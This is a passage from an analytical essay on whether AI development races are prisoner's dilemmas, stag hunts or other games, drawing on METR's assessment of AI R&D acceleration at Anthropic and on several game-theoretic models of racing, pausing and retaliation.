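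Human germline editing, which makes genetic changes that later generations inherit, is a longer case of restraint. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. One scientist broke the norm, but no rush of imitators followed, even though the basic technique is widely available. Low demand is probably part of the reason, since parents can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by having their embryos tested. The restraint may not last. By 2025, new companies were raising money for research on embryo editing.

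### Whether AI progress now sustains itself

AI might add another mechanism, because AI systems can help develop better ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power. AI that only helps with research doesn't meet this standard. Even fully automated research might not, because ideas may become harder to find.

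Cunningham and colleagues base their calculation on a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of capability. In the data they use, research effort and efficiency both tripled each year, so tripling the effort seems to be enough to triple efficiency again. Each tripling of efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, by about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple the research effort, or increase it by roughly 15% per point.

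The actual figure seems to have been lower. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that AI had made them four times as productive while the scores of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points. That is about 9% per point, so 7 points would not quite double the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate was very probably too high, but they also think the return per point is rising. In their September paper, they conclude that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, but they don't rule out that this could soon change. The calculation is rough, and it leaves out the extra computing power that companies can buy as better models bring in more revenue.

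Newer evidence came in November from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and employs Cunningham. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own version of the index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

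The doubling is also uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The index also relies on tasks that are easy to check, and Infobae reports that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier comparison period. Outsiders can't settle these doubts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reported by KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts partly on the grounds that the details could help others go faster.

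Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, it would only just reach the 15% threshold if that model scored 16 points above the early-2025 model used for comparison, and it would fall short if the gap were larger.

Forecasters disagree about whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the earlier pace plausibly due to AI. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but considers an intelligence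 explosion after that "far from inevitable". He thinks a doubling of speed is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would quickly cancel the gains from extra labour. But the shortage could still appear later, and some new algorithms may work only with ever larger training runs.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, reports a different objection from sceptics, who point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer this objection, because companies also use computing power to run experiments and AI assistants. A company can double its pace while its inputs grow quickly, so the November figures don't show that progress would keep accelerating if those inputs stopped growing. They make self-sustaining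 acceleration more plausible than in September, but don't show that it has begun.

People can sometimes stop a self-sustaining process, as operators do when they shut down a nuclear reactor by inserting the control rods. Human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic, and the company could halt its own loop by shutting off the computers. Its rivals would determine whether AI progress elsewhere then continued at much the same pace. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a rapid acceleration could turn small differences in skill between companies into large differences in power. Most companies' choices would then matter less, while the leader's could matter much more.

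## Whether a technology race is a prisoner's dilemma

In the opening example, rushing was the dominant strategy for both companies because of the payoffs in the table. With other payoffs, a self-interested company might do better by being careful. So whether cooperating leaves a developer worse off in a real race depends on how much the winner gains and how likely rushing is to cause a disaster that also hurts the developer who rushed.

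### One race, four games

Two developers are competing for a prize worth 100. Each can go slow or race. Racing can cause a disaster, in which case each developer loses 100 and neither gets the prize. The chance of a disaster is zero if both go slow, p if one races, and q if both race. If there is no disaster, a developer that races alone wins the prize, and two developers that make the same choice each have an even chance of winning, so each expects 50.

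A lone racer gains 100 with probability 1 − p and loses 100 in a disaster with probability p, so its expected payoff is 100 − 200p. Its slow rival cannot win the prize but suffers the same loss in a disaster, so it expects −100p. If both race, the probability of disaster is q, and each expects 50 × (1 − q) − 100q, or 50 − 150q. If both go slow, each expects 50.

| p | q | Lone racer | Slow developer facing a racer | Each, if both race | Game |
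|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80 | −10 | 20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 40 | −30 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 80 | −10 | −40 | Chicken |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40 | −30 | −40 | Going slow is dominant |

Suppose the risk is 0.1 if one developer races and 0.2 if both do. A developer then gets 80 instead of 50 by racing against a slow rival, and 20 instead of −10 by racing against a fast one. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy, although both developers would prefer the 50 each they get if both go slowly to the 20 each they get if both race.

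With risks of 0.3 and 0.4, racing alone brings 40, less than the 50 from joint restraint, so a developer whose rival goes slow should go slow too. If the rival races, it should race, because −10 is better than −30. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, so each developer's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to go slow. If r is the chance that the rival goes slow, going slow is worth 80r − 30 and racing is worth 50r − 10, so going slow is better only if r is above two-thirds.

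Suppose the risk of disaster is 0.1 if one developer races and 0.6 if both do. A developer should then race only if its rival goes slow. This is *chicken*, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. In equilibrium, one developer races and the other goes slow. Each would prefer to be the one that races, so each has a reason to seem reckless.

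Finally, with risks of 0.3 and 0.6, going slow is better against either choice, and self-interest alone produces the best outcome for both.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an actor therefore does better by racing than by going slow, whatever the rival does. In the stag hunt this is true only if the rival races, and in chicken only if the rival goes slow.

Against a slow rival, a developer should race whenever p is below 0.25. Against a racing rival, whether it should race depends on how much danger the developer would add by racing too. If it would add none, so that q equals p, racing is the better reply to racing unless disaster is certain. This rules out both chicken and the game in which going slow is dominant. Some of the best-known models of the AI race make this assumption, so they can produce only a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt when racing carries any risk and restraint carries no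 penalty.

### How bad a disaster would have to be

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can match people at nearly all mental work, and *superintelligence* is AI that far surpasses them. The usual argument for racing to build either one is that whoever does so first will dominate everyone else. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes two versions of this argument.

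Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed fanciful. He argued that if the United States and China took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that falling a few months behind could leave them behind permanently. He thought a treaty would be unstable because either country could break out of it too easily.

Hunter Ash contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using. A country that holds back from building AGI would have nothing to retaliate with if a rival built it in secret and kept control of it. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

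Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has long disputed the comparison with an arms race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she suggested that people who fear a world-destroying machine could try to stop anyone from building it, instead of hurrying to build a safer one first. In a 2023 article for TIME, she imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where anyone who sprints may drown everyone, themselves included. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish developer. Her argument depends on the disaster being likely enough and the winner being unable to escape it.

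In the philosophy teacher's post, both sides get 0 if neither builds superintelligence. If one side builds it, that side gains W if it keeps control, and both sides lose D if it doesn't. When its rival holds back, a side should hold back too if the chance of losing control is above W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it.

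The formula doesn't include what a side would suffer if its rival won, because a rival that isn't building anything can't win. Fear of losing therefore can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make trust much harder. Suppose W is 1, D is 9 and the chance of losing control is 20%. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back once it is about 44% sure that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be about 71% sure.

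A commenter on *AI as a Trojan horse race* pointed out that the loser is at the winner's mercy if the winner's AI does what its builders want. That fear is a good reason to demand more assurance, but not to race against someone who is known not to be racing.

The threshold also depends on whether restraint means slowing down or abandoning the technology. In the four-game example, developers who go slow still get the prize eventually, so a lone racer gives up an expected 50 and the threshold is 25%. If restraint meant abandoning the technology, the racer would give up nothing and the threshold would be 50%. Other things being equal, self-interested developers should therefore find it easier to agree to slow down than to stop forever.

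According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk of doom at 10% or more. Anyone who accepts 10% is in a stag hunt only if they think doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. Many people would say it obviously is. But a commenter pointed out that a leader might expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death, so winning could be worth an enormous amount to them.

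*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives a similar rule for two countries. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If one country accelerates while the other keeps to its normal pace, the slower country has a chance x < 0.5 of being first. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. Accelerating against a rival that keeps to its normal pace raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) before subtracting c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c and a stag hunt if it is less.

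For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain is 20. Halving either the advantage of being first or the amount by which acceleration raises a country's chances would halve the gain. A country therefore has little reason to race, even for a huge prize, if racing barely improves its chances of winning.

Abraham and colleagues consider the game of chicken unrealistic for AGI. But this conclusion depends on the cost c being the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and they acknowledge that a higher cost when both accelerate would change the game. The 2026 post similarly accepts, in a reply to a reader, that going slow could become the dominant strategy at high levels of risk if the loser's AI could cause a disaster as well as the winner's. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also suggests that adding cumulative dangers to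 a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### Whether the winner would really win

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing. A lone racer gets 4, each side gets 3 if both hold back, each gets 2 if both race, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. They then change the numbers in three steps:

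- Joint racing falls from 2 to 1, because racing increases several partly independent dangers, including AI that escapes control, misuse of AI and preventive war.
- Racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring lasting dominance.
- Joint restraint rises from 3 to 5, because cooperation reduces the dangers and brings benefits of its own, such as shared safety research.

The lower prize and the gains from cooperation turn the game into a stag hunt. The dangers in the first step alone would leave it a prisoner's dilemma, because racing still yields 4 instead of 3 against a slow rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a fast one. Those dangers only make the outcome worse when both actors race.

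But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may understate their argument, because a lone racer would face many of the same dangers. They point out that doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to study systems at each level of capability. This applies even if nobody else is racing. A serious enough danger could bring the lone racer's payoff below 3, even without any doubt about the prize.

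Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about the prize are reasonable but not conclusive. A leader might be able to dominate a rival whose AI is fifteen levels behind, but not one whose AI is only one level behind. A rival could also steal the leader's model to close the gap, or sabotage its data centres. But an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could give the leader a large lead before a rival did either. They reply that such progress would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control.

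In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this same advantage makes racing so dangerous. Nuclear powers would have reason to attack an American project before it could destroy their ability to retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. A decisive lead over rivals' AI would also probably require very rapid progress, leaving little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would gain overwhelming power within their own country as well as abroad.

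This is a strong objection to anyone who treats the size of the prize as a reason to race but estimates the danger separately. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", which is another name for a stag hunt. However, they suggest that any non-negligible danger would make both states prefer restraint, which goes too far. In the four-game example, the game was still a prisoner's dilemma at a 10% risk. For restraint to be the better reply to restraint at that risk, the racer's loss from the disaster would have to exceed 400, or four times the value of the prize. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

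They also claim that states need less assurance about each other as joint restraint becomes more attractive compared with joint racing. This isn't always true. Suppose that in the stag hunt above, a rival's racing lowers a developer's payoff by a further 90 whatever the developer does. Joint restraint is now better than joint racing by 150 instead of 60, but the developer still needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will go slow. The extra harm makes an agreement more valuable to the developer but doesn't strengthen its incentive to keep to one.

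Their own example shows how a lack of trust can cause a race. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. So it builds, although it would hold back if it were sure that China would too.

This dispute is older than AI. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote a well-known article about how states make one another less safe by arming themselves. Katzke and Futerman cite it when they describe the trust dilemma, while *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) takes it to describe a game in which arming is the dominant strategy.

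### When pausing alone could pay

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, and that a state might sometimes gain by pausing even while its rival races. In their model, racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. A state that pauses can still win later, and would then be certain to keep control. A safe win is worth 1, and each state loses C if the winner loses control.

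For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, the model's formulas give three ranges, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper charts:

- If C is below about 1.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, it is a stag hunt.
- If C is above about 8.9, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

A lone pause can pay because the pausing state keeps an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, it prevents the disaster.

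The better choice can differ between a leader and a laggard. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice, and that C is 2. The leader should pause whatever its rival does. The laggard should race, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. The more cautious state may therefore be cautious partly because it is ahead.

These results depend heavily on C and on the assumption that pausing removes all the risk. The modelled "pause" is a slower and perfectly safe way of building superintelligence. If careful development could also go wrong, a state would probably gain less by pausing.

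The paper also cites polls, open letters and new government institutes as evidence that people increasingly fear a loss of control. A leader who accepted the 15% risk estimate might easily think human extinction more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but the polls don't show that leaders believe the risk is anywhere near 15%. The paper had not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. These are reasons to look carefully at the chosen numbers, though they don't make the mathematics wrong.

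### Whether the dilemma could be permanent

A blog post, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), argues that most dilemmas between countries become easier to resolve with time, but that the race to AGI won't. Fleets that overfish a sea eventually catch less, meet the same rivals every season and can see the damage. Sustainable fishing may then become the best outcome for each fleet, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The temptation to race to AGI remains because AGI doesn't run out when people use it, the first developer to get it might win permanently, and outsiders can't easily see how far ahead or how careless a developer is.

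The comparison makes fisheries look slightly better than they are. In Dawes's pasture example, a sixth herdsman still gained by adding a bull after overgrazing had halved the weight of every animal. Damage changes the game only if it makes defection less profitable for the defector than cooperation, which it doesn't always do.

In the AGI case, the dilemma depends on the assumption that a lone racer would keep control of what it built. The post concedes that if racers expected to lose control, the game would move towards a stag hunt, and suggests that shared evidence of failures could persuade them. So the dilemma lasts only while developers believe they can race and win. More worryingly, the post points out that this belief may be false, and that if everyone mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma, they will all race anyway.

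### When restraint doesn't help society

*Why AGI is not like climate change* ranks the outcomes separately for humanity and for the developers, and puts joint restraint first for humanity. That ranking needs an argument too, because going slow has drawbacks. If AGI could cure diseases, for instance, people would die waiting for it.

Suppose that joint restraint in the prisoner's dilemma above delays the technology, and that the delay lowers each developer's payoff from 50 to 10. Joint racing still gives each developer 20. Racing is still the dominant strategy, but both developers now prefer joint racing to joint restraint. Game theorists call this *deadlock*. If nobody else is affected, there is no social dilemma, and an agreement to slow down would make both developers worse off.

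Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two considerations that make deadlock more plausible: the benefits of safe AGI are worth having sooner, and safety researchers may need more advanced systems to study, in which case waiting might not reduce the danger much. Abraham and colleagues also describe a game in which joint acceleration is best for both countries, but they consider it implausible because it requires c to be negative. Yet if c included the benefits of getting AGI sooner as well as the dangers of hurrying, it could be negative even though accidents would be bad.

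Developers can also be in deadlock even when the public would gain from restraint. If the five AI companies had all delayed, for example, each would have lost 40 and gained only 30.

The opposite can happen when the cooperators are firms that agree to restrict output. Two firms make the same product at a cost of 2 per unit, and at a price of P customers buy 10 − P units. Each firm can charge 4 or 6, and customers buy from the cheaper one. If both charge 6, they sell 4 units in total and each earns a profit of 8. If both charge 4, they sell 6 units in total and each earns 6. If only one charges 4, it earns 12 and the other earns nothing.

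This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the firms cooperate by keeping the price high. Economists measure customers' benefit as the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, which is 18 at the lower price and 8 at the higher one. A price agreement therefore gives the firms 4 more in total but leaves customers 10 worse off, which is why antitrust law generally forbids it.

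An agreement among AI companies might prevent a disaster while also keeping prices high and newcomers out, as critics of a slowdown fear. It would raise impartial value only if the reduction in danger was worth more than the delay and the lost competition. The companies' preference for the agreement wouldn't show that it does, because they might want it either to prevent a disaster or to limit competition.

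### When developers disagree about the risk

So far both players have agreed about the danger. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues both assume this and leave disagreement for later work, but the four-game example shows how much disagreement can matter.

Suppose a worried developer believes the risks are 0.3 and 0.4, while a confident one believes they are 0.1 and 0.2. The confident developer will race whatever the other does. If the worried developer knows this, it should race as well. One confident developer is therefore enough to start the race, even though each would have preferred joint restraint by its own estimates.

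Two worried developers may still race if neither knows that the other is worried. Each will go slow only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is confident and will race, it can be at most 60% sure that the other will go slow, so both race.

A developer may also be worried enough to go slow even when it knows that its confident rival is racing. It will do this if it believes the risks are 0.3 and 0.6. The technology then ends up with the developer that fears it least. That could be the one with the best safety methods, but it could just as easily be the one that has thought least about the danger.

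Developers may also trust themselves more than they trust each other. Suppose each believes the risk would be 0.1 if it raced alone, 0.3 if only its rival raced, and 0.4 if both did. Each then expects 80 if it races alone, 50 if neither races, −10 if both race and −30 if only its rival races, so both think they are in a prisoner's dilemma. An outsider who put the risk at 0.3 whichever one raced alone would see a stag hunt.

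Warnings about AI in general may do little to change this, since each developer can agree with them and apply them only to its rival. Even a developer that changes its mind about its own risk needs to know that the other has too, because in all the games Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, however dangerous it thinks that is. They therefore think cooperation between the United States and China would require reliable ways of sharing information and checking what each side is doing.

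## How rivals' responses change the payoff of slowing down

The two companies in the opening example choose only once. Real developers release one product after another, and each can respond to what the other has done. A company that rushes this year may lose its rival's cooperation next year, and that loss can outweigh the gain from rushing.

Suppose the companies play the same game every year, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and that after each year there is a chance d that they will play again. Each follows a *trigger strategy*, taking care until the other company rushes and then rushing every year after that. A company that rushes first gets 5 instead of 3 that year, a gain of 2. In each later year it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. So a company gains nothing overall by rushing first if it can expect at least one more year of play on average, which is true when d is 0.5 or more.

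Let T be the payoff for rushing against a careful rival, R the payoff when both take care, and P the payoff when both rush. Trigger strategies can sustain cooperation if d is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The companies only have to care enough about later profits; they don't have to be generous or trust each other's motives.

A milder strategy, *tit for tat*, takes care in the first year and then copies what the other company did the year before. It did very well in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Here it works only with a higher d than the trigger strategy requires, because a company facing it could rush one year and take care the next, getting 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. The company would gain 2 now and lose 3 a year later, so d must be at least two-thirds to deter it.

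Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If d is 0.8, two companies with trigger strategies expect 15 each, and two that always rush expect 5 each. If one company uses a trigger strategy and the other always rushes, the first expects 4 and the second expects 9. The choice between the two strategies is therefore a stag hunt, but one in which cooperating requires little confidence in the rival. The trigger strategy is better for a company that sees more than a one-in-seven chance that its rival is using it too.

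The threat of retaliation is weaker when one company can win the race for good, because the winner no longer has to fear its rival's response. With d still at 0.8, the companies expect four more years after this one. Suppose a company that rushes against a careful rival has a chance w of winning the market permanently and getting 5 in every remaining year. Otherwise, its rival retaliates and it gets 1 in each of those years. Rushing is then worth 9 + 16w, which is more than the 15 from continued care if w is above 0.375. A longer future raises this threshold only a little, because it also makes permanent victory more valuable. If w is above 0.5, retaliation can't deter rushing, however long the companies expect to compete.

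A known last round has a similar effect. If both companies know that the tenth year is the last, neither can lose anything later by rushing that year, so both will rush. Because they will do so whatever happens in the ninth year, the threat of rushing in the tenth can't deter either company from rushing in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

### Two earlier models of the race

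In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race with a decisive finish and no chance to respond. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals that team's safety level.

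The table gives the calculated chance of disaster in equilibrium for teams whose skills are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and which think losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by making its own AI less safe. Public knowledge of every team's skill also makes it more dangerous, at least with two teams, which Armstrong and colleagues considered surprising. The leading team can then take only as much care as its lead allows without being overtaken, so two closely matched teams take very little. Information about a rival's conduct, rather than its skill, can't help in this model, because the teams choose their safety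 only once and have no chance to act on it.

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2019) adds rivals' responses. In each round of its model, developers choose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Some are conditional cooperators, who stay safe only as long as their rival does. Strategies that earn more spread through imitation. Developers who ignore safety become dominant when the prize is near, despite the conditional cooperators, but when it is distant, conditional cooperation can keep development safe even if unsafe work is hard to detect.

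The difference comes from how much the prize is worth per round. A prize of 1,000 that is ten rounds away is worth 100 a round, far more than a developer might earn from cooperating along the way. The same prize a thousand rounds away is worth 1 a round, so the ordinary payoffs matter more. Reciprocity would therefore be weakest if AGI is only a few years off, which is also when the danger would be greatest.

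### A race against a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow AI research to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A *safety threshold*, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

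Neither firm is in danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits forever, and the risk may grow the further the more capable firm is above the threshold. Economists measure such a risk by its *hazard*, the rate at which the disaster tends to arrive. A constant hazard of 0.9, for example, means about a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time.

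Before any disaster, a firm's profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. In the main example, α is 2 and β is 1, so one more unit of capability multiplies a firm's profit by about 7.4 and divides its rival's by about 2.7. If both firms advance by one unit, both profits rise. The threshold moves at half the maximum speed, so g is 1/2.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. In the first, a firm always races. In the second, which they call pacing, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance together at speed g, so there is no risk. If one firm is ahead, the other races, and the leader slows or pauses to let it catch up whenever that has a higher payoff for the leader than staying ahead.

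The set of possible equilibrium strategies depends on the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. The two cutoffs for the effective hazard are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which equal 0.5 and 1 with the example's numbers.

| Effective hazard | Which of the two strategies is an equilibrium |
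|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

Each cutoff equals the growth rate of profits that a firm gives up by slowing down. Two firms that race together gain capability at speed 1 instead of 1/2, which raises the growth rate of their profits by 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.5, that extra growth is worth the danger to both of them. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 1 instead of 0.5, because its own progress falls and its rival's doesn't. If the hazard is above 1, a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that always races, because the safe interval is worth more than the lost growth.

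Below the lower cutoff the firms are in deadlock, since both prefer joint racing to joint pacing. Between the cutoffs they are in something like a stag hunt. They are not in a prisoner's dilemma in either range, because each firm sees the other speed up and can respond at once. A firm that breaks away therefore never gets the payoff equivalent to the 5 in the opening example. Fudenberg and Koh prove a more general result. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat to race forever after any departure from pacing can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as joint racing.

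Between the cutoffs, whether a leader gains by slowing down depends on what its rival does next. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. It can race, or it can keep to speed 1/2 until the rival catches up. The table shows what each option is worth to the leader per unit of its initial profit. The first two figures are Fudenberg and Koh's, and the third follows from their formulas.

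| The leader | The rival, once level | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races throughout | Races | 0.3448 |
| Slows, then races | Races | 0.3396 |
| Slows, then paces | Paces | 0.370 |

Slowing down lowers the leader's payoff by 1.5% against a rival that always races, but raises it by about 7% against one that will slow down too once it has caught up. The leader can't tell these rivals apart beforehand, because both race until they are level. By these figures, slowing down is the better choice if there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will reciprocate. If "not for the individual" means that slowing down lowers the actor's own payoff, it is therefore true against the first kind of rival and false against the second, even though the technology and the danger are the same.

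Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms that stay at the threshold progress faster when it moves faster, so they give up less by not racing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant hazard of 0.45, that rise changes the only equilibrium of the two from racing to pacing. But faster safety research doesn't always remove the racing equilibrium. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if g is almost 1. Greater patience also favours pacing if the danger grows during a race, because more patient firms give more weight to the later, worse stages.

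Firms that have already moved too far ahead of safety research may also refuse to wait for it. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's discount rate, the formulas imply that two firms that are level with each other would pause only if safety research could catch up in less than about 0.12 units of time. If it needed longer, both would keep racing despite the danger. So even where pacing is an equilibrium strategy, it doesn't produce safe development from every starting point.

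The numbers are illustrative, not estimates about AI. In the main example, the firms discount the future so steeply that a profit one unit of time away is worth only 5% as much as a profit today. Several assumptions also make restraint easier than it would be in practice. There are only two firms, they agree about the danger, and both know exactly where the safety threshold is. The threshold advances whatever they do, so neither has to fund safety research.

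Most importantly, the model's race has no finish. A leader earns more while it is ahead, but it can't shut its rival out or, if it waits, stop the rival from catching up. The model therefore leaves out the possibility of a permanent win, which is what made retaliation weak in the repeated game. Its middle region deserves little weight from anyone who expects the first superintelligence to bring permanent dominance.

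However, the model assumes that a disaster costs the firms only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also cared about the harm to society. The assumption also means that the racing-only region describes what is best for the firms, which may not be best for the public.

### When a rival's progress is hidden

Retaliation can start only after a company discovers that its rival has sped up. AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so a company could race for months while appearing to have slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that new capability becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed lag. A company that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that it keeps after its rival responds.

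If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Between the two, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough, at least if the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's other numbers, pacing survives a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a firm that races gains 0.30 more capability than one that paces, enough to multiply its profit by about 1.8. With a longer lag, each firm would do better to cheat and face retaliation later. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

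A firm can gain from revealing its own unreleased progress, for instance to an outside evaluator, if that persuades its rival that it isn't cheating. This conclusion is nearly the opposite of the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowing a rival's skill tempts a team to cut corners. Teams in that model can't respond to each other's choices. In this one they can, and both firms already know the state of the race when they start pacing, so visibility makes the threat of retaliation credible. An arrangement that shows companies whether their rivals are speeding up, but not how, would probably keep more of the benefit.

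Seeing that a rival has *stopped* raises a slightly different problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In this earlier model, two firms race until each chooses to stop, and neither can restart. The danger ends once both have stopped, but each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay.

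In one example, the firms have already reached the point where each would stop if the other did. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing until disaster is worth 1.18, and stopping against a rival that never stops is worth 0.74. A firm that stops first therefore risks 0.44 for the chance of gaining almost 9. If each firm knows that the other is rational, one of them eventually stops in every equilibrium unless news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. This condition is very easy to meet, since a disaster would arrive after 1 unit on average.

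The case is harder when a firm suspects its rival might never stop, whatever the danger. If it thinks this is almost certain, it races, and disaster follows in every equilibrium. With somewhat more trust, two rational firms could both stop at an agreed time, but each is tempted to keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped. Faster news strengthens this temptation because it shortens the wait for confirmation, and with it the time spent in danger.

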